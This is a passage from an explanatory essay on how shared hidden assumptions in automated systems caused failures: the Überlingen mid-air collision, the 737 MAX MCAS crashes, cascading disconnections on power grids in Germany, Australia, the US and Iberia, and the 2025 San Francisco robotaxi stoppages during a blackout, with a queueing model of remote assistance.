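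In February 2011, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee proposed remedies in *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to WatersTechnology's *13 Steps to Avoid the Next Flash Crash*, its first proposal was to extend automatic trading pauses to all but the least-traded shares and funds. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening, because a pause gives buyers time to return and stops fast traders from racing one another. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause fits this explanation, though a single recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it. Pauses limit the damage from a faulty assumption in a trading program even when no one has identified the assumption.

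### Überlingen: two instructions and no agreed order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units communicate by radio and choose opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

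This works only if both crews obey, or at least if neither does the opposite. The designers of TCAS relied on that, but the rules for pilots did not ensure it. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in its 2004 report that the international rules, national rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. Western crews generally learned to follow TCAS, but the Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protections, and TCAS as an additional aid.

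The contradiction rarely mattered, because controllers usually separate aircraft long before TCAS reacts. That night, one controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance technicians had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

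He noticed the two aircraft about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued its instructions:

| Aircraft | Controller's instruction | TCAS instruction | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tupolev | Descend | Climb | Descended |
| Boeing | None | Descend | Descended |

The controller could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen. He repeated his own, and the Tupolev's crew continued to follow it.

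Either rule would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed, and under the controller's instructions alone, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Unlike the hospital robots, which needed different rules to get past each other, these crews needed the same rule. Here too, no single designer or operator could supply the missing rule.

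In October 2002, before completing its final report, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO later revised its rules accordingly. The BFU also recommended developing a way to show controllers the instructions that TCAS gives to crews.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup

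Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which used one such sensor at a time, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it with the normal controls. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would use a familiar procedure to switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Because it counted on this response, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Carmakers similarly lower the rating of a fault that nearly every driver could control.

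The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. It found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could activate MCAS. The pilots in those tests therefore did not face the other alarms that a false sensor reading triggers. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and alerts indicated conflicting speed and altitude readings. The crews had to deal with these warnings as well as the stabiliser movement, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

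The aircraft entered service only in 2017, so there was little time to test the assumption in practice. The first known test in service came one day before the Indonesian crash, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The next day's crew did not switch it off, and the aircraft crashed. A response that varies from crew to crew is a poor basis for classing a hazard as less serious.

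The NTSB sent seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert a pilot might face during a failure, and to have other manufacturers check comparable assumptions for their aircraft. It also recommended better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and standards for displays that help pilots identify the most important fault. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and can't push the nose down repeatedly, which makes it less dependent on a quick response from pilots.

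### Mechanism, frequency and hindsight

Case reports are best at showing how a failure happened, especially when investigators can reproduce it. The Ariane board recovered both reference units and read their memories, and simulations using the flight data reproduced the chain of events. NERL could likewise run the problem flight plan through different versions of its software. Nobody can rerun the afternoon of 6 May 2010 without the large sale, which is one reason people still dispute the sale's importance. Even a good reconstruction may be incomplete, as the panel discovered when NERL found the missing 2018 check.

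These five cases can't show how often hidden assumptions fail, because official investigators seldom examine assumptions that failed harmlessly. People also remember and retell these accidents because they came from hidden assumptions, so the cases can't show what share of all accidents has that cause.

Operating records can help a little. If 15 million flight plans contain no instance of the combination that caused the failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate is below about one in 5 million. The system had processed roughly 3 million plans a year since 2018, so its clean record was compatible with a failure about every 20 months, if conditions stayed the same. The record was even weaker evidence about the software in use on the day of the failure, because the version with the extra check had processed some of those plans.

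Judging whether an assumption was unreasonable at the time is harder still. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical event ended consider that ending more likely than people who do not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. Accident investigators always know the ending, so a missing test can look to them like an obvious mistake when it may have been one of thousands of reasonable omissions.

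Documents from before the accident are better evidence than later opinions. Boeing had specific evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded a typical response time of about four seconds, but the slow responses mattered more, as in the takeover experiments.

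In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. This shows that the danger was foreseeable before the Überlingen collision, but the rules still had not changed when it happened 17 months later.

The evidence is weaker for the UK failure. NERL and its supplier argued that nobody could reasonably have predicted such an unusual combination of waypoints. That may be true of the exact combination, but NERL's specification had mentioned duplicate names, and a tester could have tried one without knowing the other conditions. It is unclear whether that test would have exposed the fault, since the failure required all four conditions.

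Ariane's engineers had a documented analysis and a record of successful flights, but they mistakenly applied both to a rocket with a different trajectory without checking the numbers. The horizontal bias was one of three variables they had left unprotected. The other two did not cause the failure, so investigators had much less reason to ask whether the engineers had a better justification for leaving those unprotected.

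## Power grids: many devices with the same protective setting

Thousands of devices on a power grid can respond to the same abnormal condition within a second, and instruments record how much power the grid loses when they do. Grids therefore provide better data than most accidents on what happens when many machines depend on the same assumption.

### Frequency, voltage and reserve

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as people use at every moment. A grid's frequency is the number of times its alternating current repeats its cycle each second, which is 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. According to the German electricity-data site SMARD, frequency falls when generation drops below consumption and rises when there is a surplus. The frequency is almost the same across a whole connected grid, so a solar panel in Portugal and a factory in Poland receive nearly the same signal.

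Grid operators keep reserve capacity ready to correct a sudden imbalance. Continental Europe's grid has about 3 gigawatts (GW) of it, or 3,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of three large power stations.

Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place. Operators control it largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power.

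When lightning or a falling branch short-circuits a power line, automatic switches usually disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second. Until then, the voltage dips over a wide area. Engineers call staying connected through such a disturbance "ride-through". Equipment also needs protective settings that disconnect it before it is damaged, so someone has to decide how much disturbance it should tolerate.

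### The German 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German solar installations had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule was sensible for a single installation, because a high frequency means there is too much power. Disconnecting one 10-kilowatt rooftop system has a negligible effect on the rest of the grid, but ten thousand of them supply 100 MW, or about 3% of the European reserve.

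By 2011, about 9 GW of German solar power could shut down at once on a sunny day, three times the reserve, according to a study by the consultancy Ecofys cited in BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation by the German forum for grid technology, counts about 315,000 installations above 10 kilowatts with roughly this total capacity, an average of 29 kilowatts each. About 105,000 of them shutting down together would have used up the reserve, but no installer could have noticed when the total passed that number.

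Suppose a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz. The inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, then disconnect 9 GW of generation and turn the surplus into a shortage of 8 GW. The reserve covers 3 GW, so the grid is still 5 GW short and the frequency keeps falling. It could reach 49.5 Hz, a second shared setting at which other small generators disconnect. NS Energy reports that the Ecofys study also identified this risk.

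The frequency can reach 50.2 Hz. When the European grid split into three parts on 4 November 2006, the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz. The split happened late in the evening, when solar panels produce no power, so it did not test the solar rule.

Testing inverters one at a time could not reveal the danger, because each inverter passed by disconnecting at the required frequency. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, published by DNV, a company that tests and certifies equipment, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

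Germany changed the rule for new installations, and in 2012 the government required new frequency settings for existing ones too. Some inverters could be reprogrammed to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. If output falls by 4% for each tenth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz, for example, 9 GW of solar power loses only 0.36 GW at 50.3 Hz. For other inverters, FNN proposed shut-off frequencies that varied by inverter type.

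The retrofit was slow because it involved network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. It covered about 400,000 installations, according to NS Energy, and VDE FNN expected to modify 8,500 to 11,000 a month, which would take three to four years. By August 2014, the programme had missed a May deadline for 90,000 of the larger systems, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The smallest rooftop systems were exempt.

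Some evidence suggests that the new behaviour works. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency in some cases, but it does not give the size of the inverters' contribution. The absence of a 50.2 Hz disaster since the retrofit is weaker evidence, because Germany did not have one before the retrofit either.

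### Inverters that misread the frequency

On 16 August 2016, during the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California, short circuits on high-voltage lines disturbed the grid, and solar inverters shut down because they detected a change in frequency that had not happened. In the worst case, about 1,200 MW of solar power was lost. The inverters in Germany, by contrast, would have measured the frequency correctly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the California event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

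An inverter works out the frequency from the timing of the voltage wave, which a short circuit can shift abruptly. If the shift lengthens one cycle by 6%, an inverter that measures only that cycle calculates 56.6 Hz, although the grid is still at about 60 Hz. An inverter set to shut down immediately below 57 Hz then shuts down unnecessarily. *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a blog post from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, describes how other inverters stopped supplying current because the voltage had left the range from 90 to 110% of normal. This happens briefly during most nearby short circuits.

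NERC issued an alert. According to the Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems*, the manufacturers whose inverters had misread the frequency recommended changes to the settings. The main change was to have the inverters wait longer before acting on an abnormal reading.

In October 2017, another wildfire, the Canyon 2 fire, caused short circuits, and solar plants again dropped out (NERC, *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*, 2018). The frequency error did not recur, which suggests that the repair had worked. But many inverters still stopped when the voltage went outside their set range, and the grid lost about 900 MW.

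Similar losses have continued. After a fault at a gas-fired power station in Texas in 2021, solar plants up to 200 miles away reduced their output by more than 1,100 MW (pv magazine USA, *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed*, 2022). WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, analyses four more events in 2024 in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power. In all four, the grid's own protection had dealt with the original fault correctly. These later events don't show that the repair failed, since inverters have many settings and the number of solar plants has grown.

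### Equipment that counts faults

Six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, a different setting helped black out all of South Australia. On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes damaged three major transmission lines. The state's treasurer told parliament that five faults in 88 seconds had caused six voltage disturbances (South Australian Hansard, 2016).

Wind turbines in the state could ride through a voltage dip, but because each dip stresses a turbine, many were set to ride through only a limited number within a short period, typically two minutes. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the Australian Energy Market Operator, found that the operator had not known about this setting. The wind farms' owners had not included it in the information they supplied when they connected to the grid. A test with one dip would not have revealed it either.

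Nine wind farms reached their limits and cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. More power then flowed in from neighbouring Victoria, until the connection overloaded and shut itself off. This left South Australia with far too little generation, and the frequency collapsed before automatic systems could disconnect enough customers. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*, AEMO concluded that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had maintained their output.

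AGL, which operated some of the wind farms, replied that its farms had performed as their design, the generator standards and their licences required. Its active turbines had all ridden through at least three faults. This is consistent with AEMO's finding, because the standards did not require a turbine to ride through six faults.

Wind farms soon began to use higher limits, and AEMO reported in an update that several could already ride through more disturbances. This makes the same failure less likely to recur, but the higher limits protect the grid only if a storm causes no more disturbances than they allow.

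In July 2024, data centres in Virginia followed a similar rule. A lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit, according to Power Magazine. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it. Reconnecting usually makes sense because most short circuits are temporary, but here each attempt caused another voltage dip, for a total of six in 82 seconds.

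Many of the data centres had backup power systems that took over after three dips within a minute and stayed on until someone reconnected the data centres to the grid by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), calls this logic "3 strikes you're out". The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The grid's rule of trying repeatedly to restore the line and the data centres' rule of switching after three dips were each reasonable alone, but the attempts to restore the line caused the dips that triggered the switch.

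Operators had not anticipated this loss, and NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns them to expect more like it. Engineers have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power station rather than a large group of customers, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. Losing customers leaves too much power on the grid, which raises both frequency and voltage. Operators brought both under control this time. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Load Loss*, recommends that operators obtain models of how large customers respond to disturbances and consider those responses when deciding how often a line should reconnect.

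Two years later, on 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused data-centre demand on the grid to fall by about 3,800 MW. PJM, the regional grid operator, says it was the largest such event in its history, after two earlier losses of about 1,500 MW each. The line's protection again worked correctly. A first group of data centres, using 2,970 MW, switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using about 1,100 MW, to disconnect as well. The two groups' combined demand is slightly more than the net fall that PJM measured.

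The warnings after 2024 had not solved the problem. NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres during the 2026 event. Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for them by the end of the year, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

### Who was supposed to control voltage in Spain

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies several interacting causes, with ineffective voltage control among the most important.

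Spain relied mainly on conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, to adjust reactive power as the voltage changed. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains how the national grid operator decided each day how many of these plants it needed for this purpose. Wind and solar plants instead had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was.

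Because the ratio was fixed, a drop in output raised the voltage. Suppose a solar plant is set to absorb one unit of reactive power for every five units of ordinary power it produces. If its output falls from 500 to 250 MW, the plant follows that setting and absorbs only 50 Mvar instead of 100, which pushes the voltage up even if it is already too high.

The rule requiring conventional plants to compensate was weak. They had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but no requirement covered their response to fast changes. Some plants missed even the 75% target, and there was no economic penalty for falling short. pv magazine reports that grid operators could not see in real time how much of the reactive power they needed was being supplied.

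Operators had another tool, large coils called shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. But staff had to connect them manually. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during oscillations on the grid, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full report, gives much of the sequence that followed:

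| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
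| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left a margin of 5 kilovolts for some plants and none for others.

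Automatic defences also rested on the assumption that the problem would be too little generation. They disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage and can raise it. The panel's simulations contradict some commentators' explanation that the grid lacked inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

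The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that it had scheduled enough conventional plants and that some did not provide the control the rules required. Endesa, which owns power stations, mainly blames the fixed ratio for renewables and says that many conventional plants had no equipment for responding to sharp changes. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed. The panel did not assign liability, and its findings support part of each account.

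The panel found that many plants had protective settings that differed from the requirements, and some disconnected too early. For others, it could not determine the cause because the owners said they had no fault records, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog that reproduces this part of the report, shows that the high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on the official scale for grid incidents. The voltage exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, but a violation had to last more than 30 seconds.

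Spain has begun to let renewable plants adjust reactive power according to the voltage. By October 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) had received 168 applications, 125 of them from wind, solar and similar plants, but only 24 of those were ready for tests. The panel also recommends automatic reactors, a maximum voltage of 420 kilovolts and checks of every generator's protective settings. It is too early to say whether these changes are enough. pv magazine reports that Red Eléctrica later warned of further sudden voltage changes, partly because the plants responsible for controlling voltage responded too slowly.

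### Rules that nobody added up

To predict how much power the grid will lose in a disturbance, an operator needs to know the devices' settings and how much power they handle. In Germany, the rules specified the setting, but nobody had compared the devices' growing total power with the reserve. In South Australia, the operator knew how much power the wind farms produced but not how many repeated faults they were set to tolerate. In Spain, operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

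The missing requirement concerns the sum. If device i handles power pᵢ and disconnects when a disturbance reaches size tᵢ, a disturbance of size x removes

L(x) = the sum of pᵢ over all devices with tᵢ ≤ x

A manufacturer can test and certify one device's tᵢ, but it can't certify that L(x) is smaller than the reserve, because that depends on every other device too. The grid operator is the obvious one to check this, but it needs the settings from thousands of owners and has to repeat the calculation as they install more equipment. The formula also gives only the first round of losses. In Spain and in Virginia in 2026, those losses increased the disturbance and caused further losses.

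### When the devices are less alike

The devices in these events were often quite different. Spain lost wind farms, solar farms and rooftop panels within about a minute. Three weeks later, high voltage disconnected every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt grids in North Macedonia and blacked out the country (ENTSO-E, 2026). After the South Australian blackout, AEMO's chairman, Tony Marxsen, pointed out that gas and coal generators had also failed to ride through earlier disturbances. He said the common element was complex control software (South Australian Hansard, 2017). NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) announces a review of cryptocurrency mines that reduce their demand during ordinary voltage dips.

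Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee different responses, because different equipment can end up with similar rules. Wind turbines and data centres come from separate industries, yet engineers in both decided to protect their equipment by counting voltage dips. The students who independently made the same programming mistakes are a smaller example.

Differences in settings help. Four of the 13 wind farms operating in South Australia stayed connected through all six disturbances, because their limits were higher or their turbines experienced the dips differently. But the differences must be large enough. Suppose ten power plants disconnect at different voltages, the lowest being 435 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts. If the settings are 1 kilovolt apart, the first plant disconnects at 435, the voltage rises to 435.5, and the second plant, set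 to 436, stays connected. If the settings are only 0.4 apart, the second plant disconnects at 435.4, the third at 435.8, and so on until all ten have disconnected.

These failures are especially severe in grids because a disturbance reaches a huge number of devices almost instantly, and a device that disconnects can make the disturbance worse for the rest. A city-wide blackout would also affect a whole fleet of identical robotaxis almost instantly, but a car that stops does not make the blackout worse, although it may block the cars behind it. The numbers from grids therefore do not apply to such a fleet, and the speed of a grid collapse probably does not either.

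Grids are also easier to check than most other groups of machines, because an operator can add up every device's contribution in megawatts and compare the total with the reserve. A city's capacity to absorb stopped cars has no comparable unit, so someone would have to decide what to count before doing the same check.

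## Robotaxi fleets: the San Francisco blackout and other mass stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area, and many stopped in the road. The cars got into difficulty over several hours, whereas equipment on a power grid can disconnect within seconds.

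Two filings to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, describe how robotaxis stopped during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), followed two weeks later. The agency wrote it with the fire, police and emergency departments.

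### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure may first ask remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. This often went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The two filings give this sequence:

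| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
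| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because cars that had already stopped still needed an answer to their request or a person to move them. Slow answers can't explain every incident. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, at a time when Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals.

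### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

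Waymo points out that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars were waiting in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and some that staff retrieved had parked out of the way. The total therefore overstates how often the confirmation rule blocked a street. It also doesn't show how serious some of the stops were, because a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once. Even at two minutes each, the stops would add up to 53 hours.

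The city needed to know where each stop happened and how long it lasted, but it had no access to that information. Waymo at first withheld even the totals as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the company still declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The city's records are also incomplete, because staff were busy with an emergency and wrote down only part of what happened. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Calls to 911 rose to 3,978 from a daily average of 2,785, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by stopped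 cars from the harm done by the blackout.

### The queue for remote assistance

Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. A simple model shows how they could fall behind. It uses the figure of 70, but its other values are illustrative because Waymo has not published the real ones.

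Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so that 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. Suppose also that all 829 cars are in the dark area at once, that each reaches a dark signal every three minutes, and that it asks for confirmation 60% of the time. The cars then make

829 × 0.6 / 3 ≈ 166 requests a minute

or 26 more than the agents can answer. If the cars asked only half the time, they would make 138, and the agents would just keep up.

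With a shortfall of 26 a minute, about 1,400 requests would be waiting after the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. But 829 cars can't have that many requests waiting, because a waiting car doesn't reach another signal and so makes no new requests. The backlog stops growing once enough cars are standing still.

The number of stationary cars follows from this. A car drives for five minutes on average between requests (3 / 0.6), so M moving cars make M/5 requests a minute. The agents can answer 140, which is enough for 700 moving cars. The other 129 are stationary: 70 are getting an answer and 59 are waiting for one. In general, if N cars are in the area and the agents can answer c requests a minute, the average stop once all the agents are busy is

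N/c − 5 minutes

The result is very sensitive to how long each request takes:

| Time per request | Requests agents can answer per minute | Cars stationary at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 210 | 52 | 20 s |
| 30 s | 140 | 129 | 55 s |
| 1 min | 70 | 479 | 6 min 51 s |
| 2 min | 35 | 654 | 18 min 41 s |

The same rule works well in a small outage. If the power fails in a neighbourhood with 80 cars, the cars make at most 16 requests a minute, and each waits only as long as it takes an agent to answer. If each request takes 30 seconds, no queue forms until about 770 cars are in the dark area. Beyond that point, each additional car lengthens the queue by one, because the agents are already answering as fast as they can. Waymo wrote that its strategy had been effective in smaller outages, as the model would predict, but it could not have learned from those outages what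 would happen in a large one.

The illustrative values can't be correct. Seven hundred moving cars would cross 7,000 dark signals in half an hour, but Waymo reported about 7,000 crossings for the whole day. The real cars must have made far fewer requests than in the model, so the agents' capacity for San Francisco requests must have been far below 140 a minute. Some agents were presumably helping cars in other cities, and some requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds.

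In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, writes that companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that is stuck behind one still waiting for an answer. The model leaves out this blocking, so it probably understates how quickly a street can jam.

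Some press accounts give a different cause. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a network failure. The remedy depends on the cause, since extra agents can shorten a queue but can't help a car with no connection. A car that can decide for itself what to do at a dark signal would cope in either case.

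### Assumptions behind the confirmation rule

The confirmation rule depended on three assumptions, whether or not anyone at Waymo had written them down. One was that cars would request help independently of each other. On an ordinary day, one car might need help with a delivery van while another needs help with roadworks across the city. These requests are unrelated, so their number stays fairly steady and a company can staff for it. In a blackout, hundreds of cars request help at once for the same reason.

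The rule also depended on somebody being free to answer, as did Waymo's hotline for the emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had slowed its answers on the hotline as well as its responses to the cars.

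Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself. In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, Waymo describes the contact between its co-chief executive and the mayor as part of its "direct accountability" to the city, but a dispatcher trying to free a blocked ambulance can't reach the company that way.

Finally, the rule treated a stopped car as harmless, which is nearly true of one car on a quiet street but not of a car in front of an ambulance. The definition of a minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to halt in its lane, and Smith has argued for four years that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, if a car pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would keep going, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4.

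Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Each check made an individual car safer if someone answered quickly. The same rule became a problem as the fleet grew, much as the hospital's waiting rule did when a second firm's robots arrived.

### Novel or foreseeable

Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge" and sees no safety or reliability issue that the commission needs to address in its rulemaking. Its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases. Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they make there.

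These changes address the cause that Waymo identified. The second is better because it prevents requests instead of helping staff react to them, but someone still has to notice the blackout and mark the right area. It may also do little for a fleet that stops for another reason, such as debris on many streets after an earthquake.

San Francisco responds that power failures, earthquakes and other disasters are certain to happen, however companies describe them. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that operators develop with local agencies, test in exercises and update as their fleets grow. It also cites an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

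Given that episode, it is hard to call the hotline's failure novel. The traffic jam was also foreseeable in general terms. Smith and another legal scholar, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications, and a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies in late 2024. None of them had predicted this particular queue of requests, but a planner could have anticipated it by multiplying the number of cars by the number of requests each might make.

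SFMTA also argues that the risk rises with the size of the fleet. In the queue model, the size of that effect depends partly on staffing. If Waymo doubled its cars and kept 70 agents, the average stop in the second row of the table would grow from 55 seconds to almost seven minutes. If it doubled the agents as well, the average stop would stay the same, but twice as many cars would be standing on the same streets. Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of agents to cars, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to its plans.

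Two safety researchers, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, largely side with the city. In a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, they argue that operators should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman says that if a company has mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

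Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the regional and city railways also had to reduce service during the blackout, so a robotaxi fleet that kept running perfectly would have been unusual. The stronger complaint is that the robotaxis blocked people responding to the emergency.

### A sudden stop in Wuhan

A robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, China, stopped more abruptly. On 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Police reported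 no injuries and blamed a "system failure". The doors could open, but some passengers stayed inside because of the surrounding traffic, some reportedly for nearly two hours.

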